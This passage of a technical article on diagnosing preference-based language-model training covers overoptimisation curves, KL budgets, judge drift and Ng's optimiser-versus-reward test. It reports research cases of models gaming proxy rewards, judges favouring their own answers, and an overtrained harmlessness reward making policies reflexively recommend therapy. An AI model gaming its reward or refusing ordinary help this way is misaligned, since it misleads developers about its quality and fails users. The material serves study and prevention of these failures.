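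These plots often use the square root of the KL divergence. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that reward rose roughly linearly with this square root for much of training. Their explanation is that doubling a small change to the policy roughly doubles the gain in reward but quadruples the KL divergence, because the divergence is at its minimum when the trained and initial policies are equal.

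The three-answer example behaves this way when $\beta$ is large. At $\beta = 10$, exact optimisation raises the average reward by 0.062 at a KL divergence of 0.0031. At $\beta = 5$, the gain is 0.127 and the KL divergence is 0.0128, so about four times the KL divergence gives about twice the gain.

### Early measurements of overoptimisation

Bai's team at Anthropic also wanted to know when they could no longer trust their reward. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained the policy on scores from the first model and used the second model to score the policy's answers as a check.

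The two reward models agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first gave higher average scores than the second, apparently because the policy had found answers that exploited errors only the first model made. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

Bai and colleagues warn that this test is not conclusive, because both models may fail in the same way. If the people who made the comparisons tended to prefer a confident tone, both halves of the data would contain that preference and both models would reward it. A growing gap between the two scores is therefore good evidence of overoptimisation, but the absence of a gap is much weaker evidence against it. The team also used a more rigorous check, in which people compared answers from copies of the policy saved at different points in training.

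Average reward can also hide opposite problems on different kinds of prompt. In an earlier version of the project, many policies responded to any sign of displeasure by recommending therapy or professional help. When the team plotted harmlessness and helpfulness separately, the harmlessness score had risen to the top of the range in the reward model's training data, while the helpfulness score was well within its range. They concluded that they had trained too hard on harmlessness and not hard enough on helpfulness.

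Later in 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how true reward rises and then falls in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised a policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

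With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. A larger $a$ makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger $b$ makes overoptimisation set in sooner. The gold score peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

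For best-of-n, suppose $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$. The gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25, and returns to zero at a KL divergence of 25. Gao's team calculated the KL divergence of best-of-n as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the score peaks at about 1,400 samples per answer and returns to zero at about 200 billion. In practice, best-of-n with these constants could pass its peak but would never lose the whole gain.

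The team chose the best-of-n formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, then tested its predictions against unseen results with $n$ up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at the start, where they say it probably doesn't hold.

Larger proxy models led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy models of every size were little better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for a 1.2-billion-parameter one.

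Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same gain, so Gao and colleagues advise against comparing optimisers by KL divergence. Plotting gold score against proxy score made the two methods look much more alike. They also found that a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the run early and didn't raise the gold score at any given KL divergence, although they caution that this may depend on their training settings.

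Random noise in the proxy can create a gap between the proxy and gold scores even when the policy hasn't found a serious flaw. If the proxy score is true quality plus noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance, then answers that score 2 above average on the proxy will average only 1 above in quality, because half of their advantage is noise. The gold curve would rise half as fast as the proxy curve, but it would never fall. If the gold score does fall, something besides this simple noise must be contributing.

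### How much movement can the data support?

Gao's team found that more comparisons gave better results, but they couldn't find a simple formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, a policy that has a KL budget of $K$ and learns from $M$ comparisons can improve true reward by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

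where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality among possible answers and $p$ is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because comparisons only give information about the answers they include, and the best of many random answers improves very slowly as the number of answers grows.

This suggests a KL budget of about $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves some of the possible gain unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Since the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, ten times as many comparisons raise the budget by only about 2.3.

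Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. The researchers used best-of-n and directly reweighted the answers' probabilities. PPO and GRPO might need a larger budget, because reinforcement learning used KL divergence less efficiently in Gao's experiments.

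Average curves also don't show which answers caused a rise in reward. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in models that answer questions about images and should refuse unsafe requests. One reward checked only the structure of the output and strongly favoured refusals. When they trained a 2-billion-parameter model on it, the reward rose while an oracle's rating fell, a pattern they call a scissor curve.

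Yao and colleagues then took only the prompts on which the trained model's answer earned a higher reward than the starting model's. The Newly Rewarded Failure Rate is the share of the trained model's answers to these prompts that the oracle classed as reward hacking. The oracle classed 42.6 per cent of the trained model's answers as reward hacking over all prompts, and a higher share where the reward had gone up. Yao and colleagues conclude that training created new failures. The comparison supports the slightly weaker claim that gains in reward went disproportionately to bad answers, because the rate doesn't account for whether the starting model's answer to the same prompt was also bad.

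### Why the usual DPO curves can mislead

DPO doesn't produce most of these curves unless developers sample answers separately. DPO software typically reports the loss, the reward margin, and the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly. All three can improve even when both answers become less likely, as in the runs mentioned earlier. Here is one pair before and after training, with $\beta = 0.1$.

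| Answer | Log-probability before | Log-probability after | Implicit reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −50 | −55 | −0.5 |
| Rejected | −52 | −70 | −1.8 |

The reward margin has grown from 0 to 1.3 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.24, yet the preferred answer is now about 150 times less likely than before. The margin grew because the rejected answer's probability fell by an even larger factor. Plotting the two log-probabilities separately shows both declines. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both kinds of answer also became much less likely on test data.

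Whether this does harm depends on which responses become more likely instead. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of it went to harmless variants such as "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely.

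The second case is worse because "No" and "Never" mean nearly the same thing. Much of the DPO update cancels out, as in the self-rewarding loops whose answers grew too alike, and what remains can raise the probability of words unrelated to either answer, or even opposite in meaning. The same thing happened on a larger scale when Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests to other answers, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Removing the pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations prevented this, and worked better than adding a loss term that rewards imitating the preferred answer.

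However, a fall in the likelihood of the preferred answers is not always a warning sign. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that developers often train the reference policy on the preferred answers first. Those answers then start out about as likely as they will ever be, so almost any change to the policy makes them less likely. In their experiments, win rates first rose as the preferred answers became less likely, and fell only later.

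Rafailov's team mainly wanted to find out whether overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different losses to the same margin. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

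For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. Runs with a weak constraint often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference policy, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. Win rates fell least with IPO, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline.

The standard DPO curves were almost no help in predicting this decline. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between the win rate and either the loss or how accurately the implicit reward ordered pairs. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline, so longer answers were not the only cause.

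Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ fitted about as well as Gao's formula, so the results support the general shape of the curve more than the exact formula.

DPO can go wrong without a visible reward error partly because its data leave most answers unconstrained. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one comparison in which the first beats the second and one in which the second beats the first. The loss is lowest when the model treats these two answers equally. It is just as low if the model gives each a probability of 0.5 as if it gives them equal but tiny probabilities and puts nearly all the rest on the third answer, which appears in no comparison. To tell these cases apart, developers need to sample answers from the saved policies and have them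 graded.

### When the judge changes too

The curves so far rely on the scorer staying the same. In Yuan's loop, the scorer changes every round, so a change in the average score from one round to the next can come from the answers, the grading or both.

To separate the two, developers can save the answers and the judge from every round, then have each judge score each set of answers. Suppose the average score a model gives its own answers rises from 0.50 to 0.75 over one round.

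| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old answers | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| New answers | 0.58 | 0.75 |

The ordinary reward curve includes only the 0.50 and the 0.75. If $J_0$ and $J_1$ are the old and new judges, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the old and new answers, the rise splits into two parts:

$$J_1(A_1) - J_0(A_0) = \underbrace{J_0(A_1) - J_0(A_0)}_{0.08} + \underbrace{J_1(A_1) - J_0(A_1)}_{0.17}$$

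The new answers gain 0.08 under the old judge. The remaining 0.17, about two-thirds of the apparent progress, comes from the new judge giving the same answers higher scores.

The new judge also scores the old answers 0.16 higher (the fourth cell, 0.66), so it has become more lenient in general. If that cell were 0.50, the extra 0.17 would apply only to the new answers. The new judge might then have learned to recognise a real improvement that the old one missed, or the answers and the judge might have picked up the same bias. Telling these apart would require some measure of true reward.

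The 0.08 may not be a true gain either. The new model trained on the old judge's grades, so it may have learned to exploit that judge's mistakes. Even without such training, a fixed judge can come to agree less with people as the cases it evaluates change, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls judge drift.

For five rounds, the full table has 25 cells, which requires 12,500 judgements with 500 prompts. To split each round's rise, developers need only one extra measurement per round, the previous judge's score for the new answers. If the judge changes at every training step, they can save copies of it at intervals and treat each interval as a round.

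The judge's instructions also have to stay fixed. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), several models judged the same 1,920 computer programs under a strict instruction and a lenient one. Changing one word of the instruction made the Llama and Mistral judges go from rejecting too many programs to accepting far too many, even though the judges' weights had not changed.

Human-labelled answers provide a firmer reference point. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studies products that a language model grades continuously. In its method, the current judge regularly re-scores a fixed set of these answers. The answers and labels never change, so a lasting shift in the judge's scores relative to the labels must come from the judge. When Li replaced one version of Gemini with another as the judge, the method identified a change of judge in all 60 runs.

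Checking a curve repeatedly creates false alarms, because each check is another chance for noise to appear significant. In Li's experiments, a standard significance test repeated at every new observation raised an alarm in 75 per cent of cases where nothing had changed. Li's method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone checks. It can still miss a problem in self-reward training, because a judge could keep scoring the fixed answers well while misjudging the new kinds of answer the policy has learned to write.

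A judge that changes during training can also improve. *J-Zero* (2026) updated its judge along with the model it trained, and tested the judge from every round on RM-Bench, a fixed set of answer pairs. Accuracy rose in every domain, though accuracy on safety was already 98.7 per cent and barely moved. The gain was largest on hard pairs, in which the better answer is written more plainly than the worse one, so a judge that favours polished writing would make the most mistakes on them.

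### Comparing a judge's curve with a rule's

When a task has an exact checker, developers can plot the checker's pass rate next to the judge's throughout training. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *SeekJudge* for models that operate a computer by clicking and typing. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO on tasks in Chrome, the presentation program Impress and the operating system. Each attempt received one verdict from the judge that supplied the reward and another from a program that checked the result against a rule.

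The team compared three judges, including their own SeekJudge, and also trained one model directly on the rule's verdicts. The first two columns show how many percentage points the pass rates rose over 75 training steps. The last column shows the success rate on test tasks, as measured by the rule.

| Source of reward | Rise under the judge | Rise under the rule | Unconfirmed rise | Success on test tasks |
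|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | – | 16.0 | – | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 31.6% |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 25.6% |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | 25.1% |

The rule confirms only about a sixth of the rise in CUAJudge's reward, though CUAJudge's curve looks by far the best. The judges here were separate from the policy and didn't change during training, so the rest of the rise must come from new behaviour that CUAJudge accepts and the rule rejects, not from a judge becoming more lenient. In self-reward, a change in the judge could also produce this gap, and you would need the answers-by-judges table to tell which cause was responsible.

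A small unconfirmed rise isn't enough to show that a reward is good. OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed rise, but its own pass rate barely rose, and the model trained with it did almost as badly on the test tasks as the one trained with CUAJudge. OS-Themis was also stricter than the rule, with a pass rate at least 13.9 points lower at both the start and the end of training.

The rule also makes mistakes. On a separate set of about 1,000 attempts, Wan and colleagues found 71 on which the rule and another model judge gave different verdicts. A person who re-checked those 71 without knowing which verdict came from which agreed with the judge on 48. Some of SeekJudge's 4.2 points may therefore be real successes that the rule missed.

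## Is the optimiser or the reward at fault?

Training curves can show that a run has gone badly without showing whether the reward or the optimiser is at fault. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford University, taught a simple test to tell which, using the example of a helicopter that learns to fly itself. The test needs only a few extra scores, so developers can do it before paying for another training run.

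### Ng's test

Ng's lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, describe a team that builds a helicopter simulator and chooses a cost function, such as the squared distance from the desired position. The team then uses reinforcement learning to find a controller with a low cost, but the controller flies much worse than a human pilot. If the controller flies well in simulation and badly in reality, the simulator is wrong. Otherwise, the team computes the cost of the pilot's flying. If the pilot's cost is lower than the controller's, the learning algorithm failed to minimise the cost. If the pilot's cost is the same or higher, the cost function is wrong, because a low cost doesn't correspond to good flying.

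In *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng (2018) repeats the test with a reward, where higher is better, and calls it the Optimization Verification test. The pilot's flight doesn't have to be perfect, only clearly better than the algorithm's.

Machine translation researchers make the same distinction. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) calls it a "search error" when the program fails to find the highest-scoring translation, and a "model error" when the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one.

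In RLHF, developers collect prompts where people prefer another answer to the policy's. They then score both answers with the reward model used to train the policy. The optimiser is at fault if the preferred answer scores higher, and the reward is at fault if it doesn't.

*Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Rita, Strub and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores needed for such a comparison. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, and used one reward model to score both its summaries and a set that annotators had preferred. A larger Llama model also rated each summary from 0 to 1 on how well it did its job.

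| Source of the summaries | Average reward | Length (tokens) | Rated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred by annotators | 4.14 | 40 | 0.94 |
| PPO without a KL penalty | 5.64 | 95 | 0.99 |
| PPO with a tuned KL penalty | 3.92 | 136 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.79 | 133 | 0.16 |

PPO without a penalty scored higher than the preferred summaries. This would mean the reward was defective if PPO's summaries were worse, but the Llama model rated them at least as highly for success, accuracy and naturalness. They were only more verbose. Ng's test therefore doesn't apply here unless the developers mainly want short summaries, in which case the reward is defective in that respect.

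DPO never used this reward model, so although its result looks like an optimisation failure, it may not be one. The test has to use the objective that the optimiser was given, which for DPO is its loss on the preference pairs. Ng illustrates this situation by comparing two spam filters, and the same approach works for DPO. Developers find a model that people prefer to the DPO-trained one and compute its DPO loss on the same training pairs, with the same reference policy. If its loss is lower than the DPO-trained model's, DPO failed to minimise the loss, and if it is higher, the loss or the pairs are at fault.

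Rita and colleagues also produced a clear example of a defective reward. They trained Llama-2 7B to continue Wikipedia articles, and rewarded it for text to which a frozen copy of the original model gave a high probability. After PPO, the average log-probability per token was −0.19, or a probability of about 0.83 per token. The human-written text scored lower, even though the model's text was unnatural and repetitive, so the reward was wrong. This was a form of self-reward with a frozen judge, so a change in the judge can't explain the result.

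### Why the test works

Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average true reward and $\hat J(\pi)$ its average proxy reward. Suppose a policy $\pi^+$ is truly better than the trained policy $\hat\pi$. Adding and subtracting the two proxy rewards splits the deficit into three parts:

$$J(\pi^+) - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{J(\pi^+) - \hat J(\pi^+)}_{\text{underscoring of the better policy}} + \underbrace{\hat J(\pi^+) - \hat J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{proxy gap}} + \underbrace{\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{overscoring of the trained policy}}$$

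Ng's test uses the sign of the proxy gap. If the gap is positive, the optimiser failed to find a policy with a higher proxy reward. If the gap is zero or negative, underscoring and overscoring must together account for the whole deficit, so the reward is defective.

Suppose the better policy has a true reward of 2.0 and the trained policy has 1.2, a deficit of 0.8. The reward model could score them in any of these ways.

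| Proxy reward, better policy | Proxy reward, trained policy | Underscoring | Proxy gap | Overscoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the top row, most of the deficit comes from the optimiser. In the middle row, the reward model prefers the worse policy. In the bottom row, reward errors make up 0.7 of the 0.8 deficit, although the positive gap makes it look like an optimisation failure. A positive gap proves that the optimiser fell short, but the reward may still be the main problem.

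We can trust the sign of the gap more than its size. Adding 5 to every proxy score lowers the underscoring by 5 and raises the overscoring by 5, but leaves the gap unchanged. Doubling every proxy score doubles the gap without changing its sign. To work out what share of the deficit each part explains, developers would have to put proxy and true reward on the same scale.

The split is a simple version of a result in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020), which compares a learned policy with the best possible one. The paper also explains why overscoring tends to be the larger of the two reward errors. If a reward model scores 100 equally good answers with independent random errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring answer will score about 2.5 too high on average, because the optimiser selects it for its error. An answer that someone chose without seeing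 the scores has an average error of zero. Liu, Shi and Sun make the same point about RLHF, where optimisation can concentrate on the answers a reward model overrates even if the model is accurate on average over the comparisons it was fitted to.

### Counting the KL penalty

If training used a KL penalty, the optimiser was trying to maximise reward minus that penalty, so the test has to compare $\hat J(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for the two policies. The rest of the argument still holds, with true reward penalised in the same way. Tang, Chen and He (2026) point out in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that a policy's KL penalty is the same whether we use proxy or true reward, so it cancels out of the reward errors.

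Here is an example with $\beta = 0.05$. It compares a policy trained by reinforcement learning with best-of-16 sampling from the reference policy.

| | Average reward | KL divergence | Penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 1.8 | 10 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.9 | at most 1.84 | at most 0.09 | at least 1.81 |

The training run is failing to maximise its own objective. A policy found without any training scores at least 0.51 higher.

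In this example, comparing rewards alone would have led to the same conclusion. But if the trained policy had reached a reward of 2.2 at the same KL divergence of 10, its objective would have been 1.70, so it would have beaten best-of-16 on reward but lost on the objective. It would need a reward of about 2.31 to match best-of-16 on the objective.

The difference in the objective also shows how much further the trained policy is from the exact solution. For a given prompt, the objective equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from that solution. Dividing the difference of 0.51 by $\beta = 0.05$ gives about 10, so the trained policy's divergence from the exact solution exceeds best-of-16's by at least 10. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the same algebra to measure how close best-of-n comes to the exact solution.

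Human-written answers are much harder to use here, because the KL divergence depends on the probability that a person would write a given answer, which nobody knows. The divergence is at most the average of $-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the human answers. If that average is 80 and $\beta$ is 0.05, the penalty could be as high as 4 or much lower. Human answers that score 1 point higher than the policy's would then prove little about the optimiser. They are more useful when training has no KL penalty, as in many GRPO runs.

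### Best-of-n as a check on the optimiser

Best-of-n avoids this difficulty because its KL divergence has a simple limit. Rank the reference policy's possible answers by reward, and let $u$ be an answer's position from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The best of $n$ answers has the density $n u^{n-1}$, which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence between these two distributions is

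$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Gao and colleagues used this formula in their overoptimisation experiments. Many researchers treated it as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Suppose a model says "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the reward favours "yes". However large $n$ is, the KL divergence can't exceed 0.69, its value when the model always says "yes". The formula gives 1.84 for $n = 16$ and keeps growing as $n$ increases.

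The formula is nearly exact for long answers, because a model seldom writes the same long answer twice. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For best-of-16 and a $\delta$ of one in a million, this bound is about 0.0005. For short answers, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate based on the reference probability of the chosen answer.

A loose bound can only make best-of-n's penalty look too large, so if best-of-n still beats the trained policy, the result stands. If best-of-n loses narrowly on short answers, the developers need a better estimate of its KL divergence.

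Another advantage of best-of-n over human answers is that the model can already write every answer selected. By Ng's test, the optimiser fell short whenever a better answer scores higher than the model's own, but a small model may be unable to write that answer however well it is trained. Shi and colleagues analyse this limit separately from optimisation. They prove that when the policy can't represent the ideal behaviour but the reward model can represent the true reward, exact RLHF still finds the best policy available to it, whereas DPO may not.

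A training run with no bugs can still lose to best-of-n because of its KL penalty alone. Gao's team found that reinforcement learning often uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in reward. Comparing the reward and the penalty separately shows which is responsible for the loss. If the trained policy also has a lower reward than best-of-4, whose KL divergence is at most 0.64, the training has achieved very little.

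An optimiser that beats best-of-n may still be at fault. If only one answer in 1,000 is good, 16 samples will include a good one less than 2 per cent of the time, so the optimiser and best-of-16 may both miss it. Another check is to run a second optimiser on the same reward. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared a new algorithm with PPO in this way, using a range of penalties, and both reached about the same reward at a given KL divergence. If only one of them had been faulty, their rewards would probably have differed.

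Best-of-n can also test the reward, because it involves no training that could go wrong. Developers increase $n$ and have people grade the selected answers. If the grades fall as the reward rises, the reward is defective. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies a gentler version that chooses among the $n$ answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely, and finds that it reduces overoptimisation, especially when the proxy reward is poor. So if people prefer the gentler version's answers to those of ordinary best-of-n, the reward model's highest scores are probably unreliable.

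### When the comparison misleads

The reward and the optimiser can both be at fault. Suppose the policy's answers score 1.9 on average, the answers people prefer score 1.5, and best-of-16 scores 2.4 at a small KL divergence. The reward ranks the preferred answers too low, and the optimiser has missed answers with a higher reward. Improving the optimiser before fixing the reward could make the model worse.

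*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019) replaced the approximate search usually used in machine translation with an exact one and found that the highest-scoring translation was often empty. The approximate search had missed these empty translations, which hid the defect. In one English–German system described in the survey, translation quality peaked when the search kept ten candidates at a time, and a wider search made the translations too short.

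This also complicates tests that rely on quality alone. *Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance* (2017) had one translation system choose from another's list of candidates. If the chosen translation was better than the first system's own, the paper took this as a sign that the first system's search was at fault. But the other system's list may have left out bad translations that the first system would have scored highly. The better translation shows a search error only if the first system also scores it higher than its own. Similarly, people may prefer best-of-n's answers to the trained policy's only because best-of-n has optimised a bad reward less strongly.

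Another difficulty is that preferred answers may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Tang and colleagues prove that the reward model's average error on a policy's answers is at most

$$C \times (\text{root-mean-square error on the training data}), \qquad C = \sqrt{1 + \chi^2}$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy's answers are from that data. Suppose the training data come from the reference policy in the three-answer example, and the root-mean-square error is 0.1. For the exact optimum at $\beta = 1$, $C$ is 1.3 and the limit on the average error is 0.13. For a policy that always gives answer C, the limit is 0.22. For one that always gives an answer with a reference probability of one in a million, $C$ is 1,000 and the limit is useless. Most long human answers are far rarer than that.

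A reward model that gives an unfamiliar human answer a low score is still wrong, but that error might not be what spoiled the run. Developers can avoid this problem by sampling 16 answers from the policy and asking people to choose the best. The chosen answer is then one the policy can write, and it resembles those the reward model scored during training.

Opposite faults can cancel out in an average. If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher on half the prompts and 1 point lower on the other half, the average proxy gap is zero. Ng therefore recommends attributing each error to either the scoring function or the search, then counting how many come from each. If 95 per cent come from the scoring function, even a perfect search would remove only about 5 per cent of the errors. A language model's answers vary, so it is better to score several answers to each prompt than to rely on one.

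With self-reward, the judge may also favour its own style. Suppose it correctly scores a human answer 0.3 points higher on quality but gives the policy's answer a 0.4-point bonus for familiar wording. The policy's answer then wins by 0.1, and the test indicates a reward defect. But the bonus cancelled out during training because every candidate came from the policy, so the real cause might have been a stalled optimiser.

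The evidence for such a bonus is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the effect by only about 8 per cent, so hiding names is not a remedy. However, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed differences in style by using a task in which models made selections instead of writing text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know whose selection they were scoring, and returned when the selections were labelled, even falsely. These results suggest that wording and labels both affect self-preference.

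Using preferred answers from the policy itself removes most of this problem too, because any bonus applies to both answers. If the preferred answers have to come from elsewhere, developers can adapt Roytburg and colleagues' baseline and replace the policy's answer with a similarly poor one from another model. If the judge then ranks the preferred answer higher, it was probably favouring its own style; if not, it probably can't judge that question. Wherever the preferred answers come from, the scores should come from a saved copy of the judge that trained the policy.

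### The reward-result gap

Another way to isolate the optimiser is to ask which reward the finished policy appears to maximise. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, define the reward-result gap as the difference between the reward model and the reward that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the policy. (Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to the reward that would explain it.)

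With a KL penalty, the implicit reward is exactly this recovered reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Suppose the reward model gives two answers to a prompt scores of 3 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.05. After exact optimisation, the answers' log-ratios to the reference policy would differ by 2/0.05 = 40. If they differ by only 10, the implicit rewards differ by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 instead of 2, and the shortfall of 1.5 is due to imperfect optimisation.

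The implicit reward can reveal an optimisation failure only when compared with the scores used in training. In the background section's stalled run, the implicit reward is zero for every answer even though the reward model's scores differ, so the two don't match. In the run with the flat reward, they match because the scores are also the same for every answer.

A zero gap does not show whether the reward is right. Leike and colleagues discuss errors in the reward separately, as reward hacking. They list many possible causes of a reward-result gap, including rewards that are too sparse or of the wrong order of magnitude, badly chosen training settings and too little exploration. Some of these causes are properties of the reward and can occur even when it ranks every answer correctly. For example, dividing all the scores by 10 has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying $\beta$ by 10.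 Fixing an optimisation failure can therefore sometimes involve changing the reward, and Leike and colleagues suggest that developers may need to adapt the reward model to the agent's particular weaknesses.

### Failure on new prompts

A policy can also do well on its training prompts and badly on new ones. Ng's check of the simulator addresses a similar problem, in which a controller meets its objective in simulation but flies badly in reality.

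Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, include this in their analysis. They limit a policy's shortfall from the best possible policy by the sum of three errors:

- The concentration error arises because a finite set of prompts gives an imprecise estimate of the best achievable objective.
- The optimisation error is the difference between the trained policy and the optimum on the training prompts.
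- The generalisation error is the difference between the trained policy's results on the training prompts and on all prompts.

With $n$ prompts and $T$ steps of ordinary gradient ascent, the shortfall is at most of order $T^{-1/4} + n^{-1/2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the step term takes 16 times as many steps, and halving the prompt term takes four times as many prompts. More steps can't make up for too few prompts. The result assumes that the reward is linear and that the true reward is available during training, so the bound has no term for reward error.

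Tang and colleagues include reward error, but they study a different quantity, which is how far a policy's measured objective can be from its true one. Their analysis also covers sampling error and the effect of clipping, but it has no term for a failure to optimise. Many developers clip log-ratios to keep extreme values from destabilising training. If the code clips them at 5, an answer with a log-ratio of 12 is penalised as if its log-ratio were 5. A developer who then runs a test that uses the full KL divergence could wrongly blame the optimiser, because training never applied the full penalty.

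Their limit on sampling error is useful for planning the test. With rewards between 0 and 1, $n$ prompts and $K$ answers to each, the error is at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}\,(1 + 2\beta\tau)$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where $\tau$ is the clipping threshold. Take $\beta = 0.05$, $\tau = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Eight answers to each of 500 prompts give a limit of 0.18, and two answers to each of 2,000 prompts give 0.11. Both require 4,000 answers, so it is better to spend them on more prompts. These are worst-case limits, and the actual error will usually be smaller.

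Developers can check for a failure to generalise by running the comparison with best-of-16 on both training prompts and new ones. Suppose the trained policy's objective is 0.2 higher than best-of-16's on the training prompts but 0.3 lower on the new ones. Testing only the new prompts would suggest an optimisation failure, even though the optimiser did well on the training prompts. Best-of-16 has not been trained on either set, so it is a fair baseline for both.

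### From symptom to next test

Some researchers have tried to automate this diagnosis. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which covers rewards that language models design for simple game-like tasks, flags a run for possible reward hacking if its average reward is above 0.5 but it completes fewer than 20 per cent of tasks. It flags the reward as possibly too weak if the average reward is below 0.1 and the run completes fewer than 10 per cent of tasks. The paper calls the first rule a heuristic, not proof, and reports false positives in some environments.

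Flat curves are especially easy to misread, because a noisy reward can produce the same curve as a weak optimiser. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) describes simulated tasks on which reward and success both stayed near zero, and attributes this to noise in the reward that made learning difficult. The reward may also fail to affect the updates as intended. *LocusRL* (2026), which studies language models as sources of reward in competitive games, found that different reward settings can produce nearly the same updates, and that win rates alone don't reveal this.

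The table lists common symptoms, the most likely cause of each and a test that could confirm it. Some of the tests require a new training run with one component changed.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n beats the policy on reward minus the KL penalty | The optimiser fell short | Check whether the policy loses on reward, on KL divergence or on both |
| The policy's answers score higher than answers people prefer | Reward defect | Increase $n$ in best-of-n and have people grade the results |
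| Reward rises while human grades fall | Overoptimisation of a defective reward | Read the answers whose reward rose most |
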